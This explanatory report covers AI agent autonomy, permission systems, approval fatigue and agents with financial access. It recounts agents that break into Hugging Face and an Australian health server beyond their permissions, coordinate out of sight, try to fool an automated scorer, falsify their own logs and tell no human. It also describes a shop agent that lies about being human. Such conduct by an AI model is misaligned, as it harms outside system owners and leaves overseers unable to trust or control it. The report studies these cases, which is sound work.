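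According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents exploited flaws in that store to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. They then used login details they found exposed online to break into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, as well as credentials for its internal messaging. They also took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

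Two researchers from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' conduct. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

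The investigators found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for getting the flag in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that they were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had and received full marks.

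Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to examine what 100 of the attackers who joined in the busiest hour wrote around the time they joined. An attacker could have several reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
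| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason in about 60% of cases and solutions in about 30%, though the two were often hard to tell apart. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for their analysis. They found that it tended to take the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading.

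The third row comes closest to what Omohundro described. OpenAI likewise reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. These agents were far from optimal planners. Many had no clear idea of how Hugging Face would help them, but they still treated access as potentially useful.

But the evidence suggests that access was a means to an end. One agent, which had assigned work to many others, hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs they had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when the agents found no connection. An agent that valued control over servers for its own sake would have had no reason to stop. This evidence is incomplete, because the investigators did not examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's research cluster.

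Helping other agents is harder to explain as a step towards an assigned task. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and wrote that the results would help their peers. No person had asked them to. Training is the most likely origin of this behaviour, because OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams and believes the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. Other agents also pressured the volunteers, and several volunteers thought their own tasks were already lost, so they had little to give up. This is the closest the 2026 incidents come to a self-originated aim, but it isn't a convincing example.

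Many of the agents recognised that they had no permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It took this message as authorisation, though the third agent had no right to authorise an attack on Hugging Face. A few agents refused to take part. Hardly any considered telling a human what was happening, and there is no record of any doing so.

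The difficulty of the test contributed. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The software and instructions around the model also mattered. When OpenAI later gave a model the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, its tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Training had probably made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. The outside investigation did not cover these causes. The Decoder reported that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether specific training runs produced such conduct.

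Agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, these were all small and obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggests that they meant to deceive the scorer and gave little thought to human readers. An investigator who uses an agent's record to establish its motive would have to check whether the record is true.

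### The Medicare statistics portal

An earlier intrusion by an OpenAI agent came to light only in September 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then broke into the server behind a public website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

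OpenAI told the agency that runs the site that the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials, or that it had kept a way to get back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign of a wider compromise, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

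The order of events suggests that the agent was pursuing its assigned research question too far. When it was blocked one way, it tried another, and OpenAI says its models were attempting to look up answers. Only the test file doesn't fit this explanation well, since writing a file doesn't help answer a question about medical spending. The agent may have written it to check how much control it had. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agents there had similarly been mapping out what they could do. But there is little public evidence about the Medicare agent's motive. It comes mostly from what OpenAI told the Australian government, and nobody outside the company has published an analysis of the agent's reasoning.

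The agency had not noticed the intrusion on its own. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed a warning on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the intrusion. The email sat for a day and a half in an inbox for tips from the public. The agent's task was long over by then, but if the agent had kept its access to the server, it could have used it all summer.

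Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has been developing training environments meant to teach its models to stay within their original task and permissions, even when they find exposed login details or other agents try to persuade them. It is harder to test whether a model has learned this than to test its skill. When an agent can solve its task within the rules, its behavior shows little about what it would do otherwise, so the test has to make the permitted route hard and leave an unpermitted one open.

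## How people grant access and independence

An agent starts with access that people gave it, even if it later takes more for itself. One grower makes every choice in the greenhouse, but in most organisations at least four parties share the decision, and each sees only part of what the agent does.

| Party | What it decides | What it can see | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | The default settings, such as whether the agent asks before acting | Requests to its model, often without their context | Customers and reputation |
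| Organisation that deploys the agent | Which tools, accounts and credentials to connect | Its own systems and bills, and the agent's actions if it keeps a log | Money, data and working time |
| User | Whether to approve an action or stop being asked | Approval prompts and finished work | Their own files and time |
| Owner of an outside system | Often nothing | A request with a valid key, or signs of an intrusion | Data, money and customers' trust |

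Defaults matter because they apply to everyone who doesn't change them. Claude Code used to ask before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which uses the reviewing model described earlier instead of asking the user, the default for new sessions on several plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, while non-interactive runs still started in manual mode.

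A developer knows much less about agents that other companies build on its models than about its own agents. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it cannot reliably link such an agent's separate requests into one session. It also cannot tell whether a trade the agent orders takes place.

Deploying organisations could fill this gap by keeping logs, but few seem to. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), only 20% of the 203 surveyed developers who use coding agents reported logging or auditing what the agents did.

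A permission prompt shows the user a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Users may also overestimate how well they understand their agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 73% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 63% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed. One interviewee could not tell at all what sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts, were doing.

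The gym, Hugging Face and the Australian health agency had not agreed to what an agent did to them. Auto mode gives outsiders some protection through a default rule against modifying shared resources that the agent did not create. But the developer writes that rule, and the developer's customers can change it.

The person who loosens a permission saves time, but someone else may bear the loss. The gym member who lost a place had no say, unlike Lemkin, who had at least chosen to try the agent that deleted his database. A contract or a court may later shift the loss back to the user, but a user deciding whether to click "approve" has little reason to consider how a mistake could affect strangers.

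### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by the user's role. To show that a developer can choose the level, they use the same model, tools and task at every level. The task is to write a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work. The agent suggests searches and summarises articles on request. |
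| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views. The user can request changes but may be unable to take over. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential. |
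| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything. The user can read a log or press an emergency off-switch. |

In the fourth role, Feng and colleagues' approver hears only about obstacles and important actions. This is easy to confuse with having to approve every command, which means supervising an agent with low autonomy. When Wu and colleagues tried the five levels in a pilot, participants found them slow and difficult to interpret. The final survey used a plain scale from close supervision to independent work.

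On that scale, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities, such as documentation and security work, explained only 2%. The independence an agent gets therefore seems to depend more on who is using it than on the type of work. Neither factor explained the remaining 70%.

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit evaluator, with an "autonomy case" arguing that the agent stays at or below that level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment would require a renewal, though renewal could be faster for minor changes.

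Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level of autonomy with an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a pass mark, a person gives it more help in each further round until it passes, and the least help it needs to pass determines its level. This partly conflicts with their own separation of autonomy from capability, because a weak agent that never asks for help would fail alone and get a low level, even though its developer designed it to run unsupervised.

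A certificate also could not guarantee that the user pays attention. An agent certified at level 4 could in practice run at level 5 if its user approves everything. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" and detect a misaligned agent that exploits it. They point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

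### What Anthropic found in its usage records

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, drawn from Claude Code and from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. The Claude Code data cover whole sessions, but almost all of those sessions involve programming. The API data cover thousands of customers and more kinds of work, but the researchers could study only one tool call at a time. Privacy rules prevented them from reading the underlying records, so Claude classified the records for them.

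Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did this in over 40% of sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

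Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and may have been more permissive from the start. The interruptions are also weak evidence that supervision prevents harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists, and a deletion that takes a second would finish before anyone could interrupt it.

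Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

The agent also limited its own independence. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered users a choice of approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting.

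Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, and Claude scored each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. In the sample, 0.8% of the actions (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%).

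These figures depend on what Claude could infer from the text around each call. Anthropic's staff checked the labels and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The true share of calls with human involvement is therefore probably below 73%. Reversibility is also hard to judge from one call, because a deleted file is recoverable only if somebody kept a copy.

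The figures also depend on the sampling method, which counts each call separately, so a thousand small edits count a thousand times as much as one large payment. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, partly because an agent makes many calls when it edits files. Anthropic also believes that many of the riskiest-looking actions, such as hiding code that steals login keys, were security tests.

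### Whether people grant too little

Anthropic concludes that people give models less independence than the models can handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. By contrast, only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes.

Anthropic acknowledges that its figure is the time the agent spent, while METR's is the time a person would need. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour job in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already contain as much work as METR's estimate allows. METR's tests also carry no real-world consequences, and its estimate is for jobs that the agent fails half the time. Few growers would say that an agent can handle such a job.

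Anthropic's other evidence is somewhat better. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' habits and the product had limited their length. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But people may have intervened less because the agent improved, in which case the figures are not evidence that they had been too cautious before.

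"Handle" can mean finishing the work or staying within what the user authorised. Neither METR's estimate nor the length of a turn measures whether an agent stays within those limits. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could sustain long and difficult work, but they used that ability on a system they had no permission to enter.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one request after another tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts by Anthropic's earlier count, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too.

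Anthropic paid for a study of whether people pay attention to the requests they approve. In it, 1,053 professional testers did coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. At some point in each session, the organisers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

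The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been people who click faster anyway.

Independent evidence supports this. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from AI agents during seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of the reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later part. Comments fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the study had no direct measure of code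 quality, and some of the rise in approvals may be a reasonable response to better agents.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to examine requests less closely. So did those who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers.

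In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Some people switch the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the actions were approved automatically.

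*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to show that asking about everything can be less safe than asking about less. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose a session has 200 prompts, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to appear anywhere. If the user catches it 17% of the time in the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that, the overall chance is

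(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) ÷ 200 = 8%

Now suppose a filter shows the user only the 20 riskiest requests, and these include the dangerous one nine times in ten. The chance becomes

0.9 × 17% ≈ 15%

The user reads a tenth as many requests and is nearly twice as likely to stop the dangerous one, but the dangerous request still gets through about 85% of the time.

Users can also set rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants decided on every action themselves, left some decisions to a model, or wrote four standing rules. Salerno and colleagues report that, among 113 participants, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which returned the decision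 to them during the day, and they then approved most of the overreaching actions. The model had referred all seven to a person.

### A model as the approver

Auto mode leaves most of these decisions to a model. Edits to files inside the project and actions that only read information go ahead without review. The rest go to a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags.

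Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own staff. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of them, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of missed actions from about 7% to 17% among the 52 real overeager actions described earlier.

When the system wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, because it receives the reason and looks for another way. A deletion that the system fails to catch can do far more harm. Accepting more misses to get fewer interruptions makes sense mainly if the interruptions would lead users to turn off all checks. Anthropic says the system is much better than having no checks but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

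The study with 1,053 testers suggests that few people are that careful. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved, and missed only six that a tester had caught. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode works better than constant prompts, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation.

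How well Claude Code's auto mode catches risky actions depends heavily on how obvious the danger is. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of research from Hong Kong and Zurich, reports that auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users had chosen their own modes, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what.

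In another test, Anthropic hired an outside company to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% when Claude models ran with no permission checks, so nearly all of the protection came from the models rather than the approver.

### The work left to people

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a similar problem in industrial control rooms. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and take over at the most difficult moments with skills that have faded from lack of use.

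Auto mode goes back to asking the programmer for manual approval after the agent's reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. The programmer, who may not have looked at the work for hours, then has to judge the actions the reviewer keeps blocking.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as reviewing code they had not written, as very or extremely demanding. About half sometimes worked without an agent so that they could understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. This may slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

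Programmers also have an advantage over control-room operators, because they can often test a change before releasing it and restore an earlier version afterwards. Some physical damage, such as a crop freezing, can't be undone. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance than in software.

Commercial pressure favours granting more independence. Vorwerck (2026) writes in *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, that reviewing every command "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more pull requests. Teams that choose auto mode may already have been more productive, but a manager comparing two teams sees the finished work and not the near misses. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, also offers an automatic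 reviewer and a full-access mode, so a company whose agent constantly asked for approval could lose customers.

Users also push for fewer permission checks. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the tool run some commands without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, adopted auto mode because its engineers were bypassing the checks entirely to avoid the prompts.

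Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Such a rule would slow down a product Anthropic sells, but the independent studies of fatigue support the company's doubts about constant approval. Those studies do not show that users want to give agents unlimited freedom. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

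## Giving AI agents money and accounts

How well a bank can limit an AI agent's spending depends on how the customer connected the agent to the money.

### Six ways to give an agent financial power

These arrangements run roughly from the least power to the most.

| Arrangement | What caps the loss | Whether a payment is reversible | Whether the bank can tell the agent from its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
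| Read-only access | The agent can't pay anyone | There is no payment to reverse | Usually, if the agent has its own connection |
| Prepared payment that a person confirms | What the person approves | As reversible as the owner's other payments | Often not, but the owner makes the final decision |
| Separate funded account | The money in the account | A completed trade usually isn't | Yes, if the agent has its own connection |
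| Delegated payment credential, such as a virtual card | The card's limit | Often, through a card dispute | Yes, if the issuer made the card for the agent |
| The owner's password | The balance, any credit and the bank's own transfer limits | Depends on the type of payment; instant transfers are hard to recover | Not reliably |
| Control of a cryptocurrency wallet | The money in the wallet | Only if the recipient sends it back | There is no bank to check |

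Customers usually arrange read-only access through an open-banking provider, a company that passes account data from banks to other apps. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) gives the example of Meta's personal agent Muse, which uses the provider Plaid to analyse a user's spending. Some users give Plaid their bank password, while others approve the connection on the bank's own site, which lets the bank see which company is reading the data and cut that company off without locking out the customer. An agent with read-only access can't spend money, but it can still leak what it reads.

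When a person has to confirm each payment, approval fatigue can lead them to approve payments without checking them. A separate account or a virtual card avoids this problem because the bank or card issuer enforces the limit. The owner can also delete a virtual card without affecting their main card. But it is easier to win a card dispute over a theft than over a purchase the owner allowed an agent to make.

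An agent that logs in with its owner's password can do whatever the owner can. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* points out that such an agent has no limits of its own and leaves no separate record of what it did.

Transfers from a cryptocurrency wallet require a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone who has the key can copy it, and the owner can't cancel it like a card. If the key leaks, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before someone else takes it. Some wallets run software that enforces a spending limit, which makes them more like a separate funded account.

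### The dispute over agents in bank accounts

In October 2026 several large US banks objected to customers giving agents their passwords. The immediate trigger appears to have been Muse, which Meta had launched several weeks earlier. On 13 October JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab described similar policies three days later.

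Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* on 22 October that major banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts, and that some agents had attempted actions that appeared independent of the customer's instructions. Mills relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, including bank executives. Reuters confirmed through two unnamed people that banks were blocking agents, but IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the claim about independent actions came only from Axios.

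In most of these "unauthorised" cases, the customer had given the agent permission but the bank had not. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that the agents were largely following their users' instructions and were not hacking or draining accounts. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, drew the same distinction, saying that sharing a password with an agent may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack.

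The more serious claim is that some agents also acted without the customer's permission. In one example, an agent called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. The public evidence is thin. Mills' own sources said many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so a bank can't easily know that an agent departed from its instructions unless the customer complains.

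Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed customer losses in either the Axios or the Reuters reporting. Morgan Stanley had started blocking agents, but a spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

The banks' responses differ. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes Bank of America's position, and EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts* describes PNC's.

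| Institution | Response |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that log in as the customer; allows read-only access through providers such as Plaid |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks third-party agents |
| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable; wants a person to approve money leaving an account |
| Citigroup | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions; allows read-only access through certain providers |
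| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents; is building a connection that lets agents read data but not move money |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block; from 24 November 2026, customers use agents at their own risk |
| PNC | From December 2026, bars third-party agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits it |

Schwab's chief executive said the firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by AI agents to move clients' money. That is a small number for a large broker, but it covers only the agents that Schwab recognised. A banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block such transactions, while Mills' sources said it was very hard to tell an agent from a person. Both could be true if some agents are much easier to recognise than others.

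Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move a customer's savings to a competitor that pays more interest. Several are building their own agents. The security concern may still be valid, but read-only access serves both purposes, because it prevents an agent from making a costly mistake and keeps deposits at the bank.

Meta says it is developing Poppy, a protocol that would let an agent signal to a company that it is acting for a customer. This could help a bank apply separate limits to agents that identify themselves. A criminal's program could leave out the signal, or send a false one if banks had no way to verify it.

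### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 protects consumers against unauthorised transfers from their bank accounts. A consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 after that, and a consumer who ignores a fraudulent transfer on a statement for more than 60 days can lose more.

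But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access to the person who made it. If you lend a friend your card to withdraw $50 and the friend takes $500, you normally bear the loss, unless you had already told the bank that the friend could no longer use the account.

By analogy, a customer who gives an agent a password to pay a $90 electricity bill will probably bear the loss if the agent pays $900. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* concludes that customers would be highly unlikely to get their money back. That conclusion is reasonable for the simplest case, but other cases are harder to judge.

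Suppose a prompt injection leads the agent to pay a criminal. The official commentary on the regulation that implements the Act treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the means of access by fraud. The criminal never had the password and only influenced an agent that did. A court could decide that the agent made the transfer, using access the customer had given it, or that the criminal made it by fraud. If a thief instead steals the password from the agent's developer and logs in directly, the customer has a stronger claim, having never given the thief access.

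Banks are trying to settle these questions by contract. Under JPMorgan's new agreement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. In November, TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reported that Citibank, Citizens and PNC had adopted terms that hold the customer responsible for the agent's errors, and that Citibank's apply even if somebody hacks the agent. Such terms can't remove every protection, because the Act voids agreements in which consumers waive their rights under it. EURweb also cautions that a warning in a contract doesn't automatically make the customer liable for every loss.

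A customer can tell the bank that an agent no longer has authority, but the bank can't block an agent it can't distinguish from the customer. National Law Review advises banks to be ready to change the password and reset the registered devices when a customer asks.

The Act covers only personal accounts, so a company whose AI agent makes purchases has to rely on its contract and other commercial law. The Act also doesn't cover transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell shares through a registered broker.

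US regulators have not settled how agents should get access to accounts. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share account data for free with companies that a customer authorises. A federal court blocked enforcement of the rule, and in August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review. The bureau had not yet decided whether banks may charge for access or who counts as a customer's authorised representative. An agent's developer might qualify, but access to data would not by itself give the agent a right to move money.

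### Robinhood's separate accounts

On 27 May, the US broker Robinhood (2026) announced a service that lets customers' AI agents trade and shop for them. A customer opens a separate trading account, deposits money in it and connects an agent, which can trade only with that money. For shopping, the agent gets a virtual credit card with a spending limit that only the customer can change. The customer can require approval for each purchase, see the agent's activity as it happens and disconnect the agent at any time.

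In late September Robinhood added agents that need no technical set-up and offered them to all of its roughly 29 million customers. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), more than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts, and Robinhood counted nearly 30 million agent transactions a day. If all of those transactions came from these accounts, each account averaged about 200 a day, so the count may include requests for data as well as completed trades.

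Robinhood has an easier problem than the banks because the agent's orders arrive through a separate connection. Its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did, which helps when the two differ. A bank that sees only a login with the customer's password has no comparable record.

The separation is incomplete, however, because a connected trading agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers and order history, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. Once that data reaches the agent's provider, Robinhood no longer controls its security. The deposit also caps the loss only if the agent can't take on debts larger than the account. The service began with shares, but Finder reports that it has since expanded to options and cryptocurrency. Robinhood warns that certain complex options strategies can lose more than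 the original investment, so the customer could lose more than the deposit if agents can use them.

Robinhood, like the banks, puts the loss on the customer. It disclaims responsibility for what agents decide and says that acting on an agent's suggestions is much like asking a friend or the internet. Roberts thinks it is unclear who would be legally liable. The companies' commercial interests help explain why they treat agents so differently, since a broker can earn more when its customers trade more, whereas a bank loses cheap funding when its customers move their deposits.

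### Project Vend

A spending limit doesn't make an agent better at business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested this by having a model run a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic and its partner, the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, called the model Claudius.

The first phase lasted about a month in spring 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes instructions telling the model to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers, who were Anthropic staff, through the Slack messaging service.

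Claudius lost money. According to The Decoder, it turned down $100 for a product worth $15, invented payment details and gave discounts to people who asked for them. Employees also talked it into stocking cubes of tungsten, an expensive, dense metal, and it sold them at a loss. Futurism, citing The New Yorker, reports that one day's sale of the cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17%. Claudius also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

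Claudius could never pay suppliers directly, so a person could check each purchase. This didn't prevent the losses, because Claudius set the prices and could sell even sensibly bought stock for less than it cost.

In the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, track customers and orders, and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic charted the profits but did not state a total.

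One of the new agents, Seymour Cash, was a chief executive meant to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency toward customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

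Cash's bookkeeping was also unreliable. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, when it was $12,350.80. The error is small, but an owner would need to check an agent's reports against the bank's records.

Some other errors had little to do with pricing. Both agents were ready to lock in a price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Claudius offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though nobody had authorised it to hire anyone. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become the real chief executive.

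Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. But it changed the model, tools and instructions during the same project, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have improved its results even without any change to the agent. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal found new ways to get free goods when Anthropic let them run the same set-ups.

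### Many agents moving money together

Millions of agents that make the same decision at the same time could affect a bank or a market, whereas one badly run shop affects few people. This risk is projected, and nobody has reported that consumers' agents caused a bank run or a market crash.

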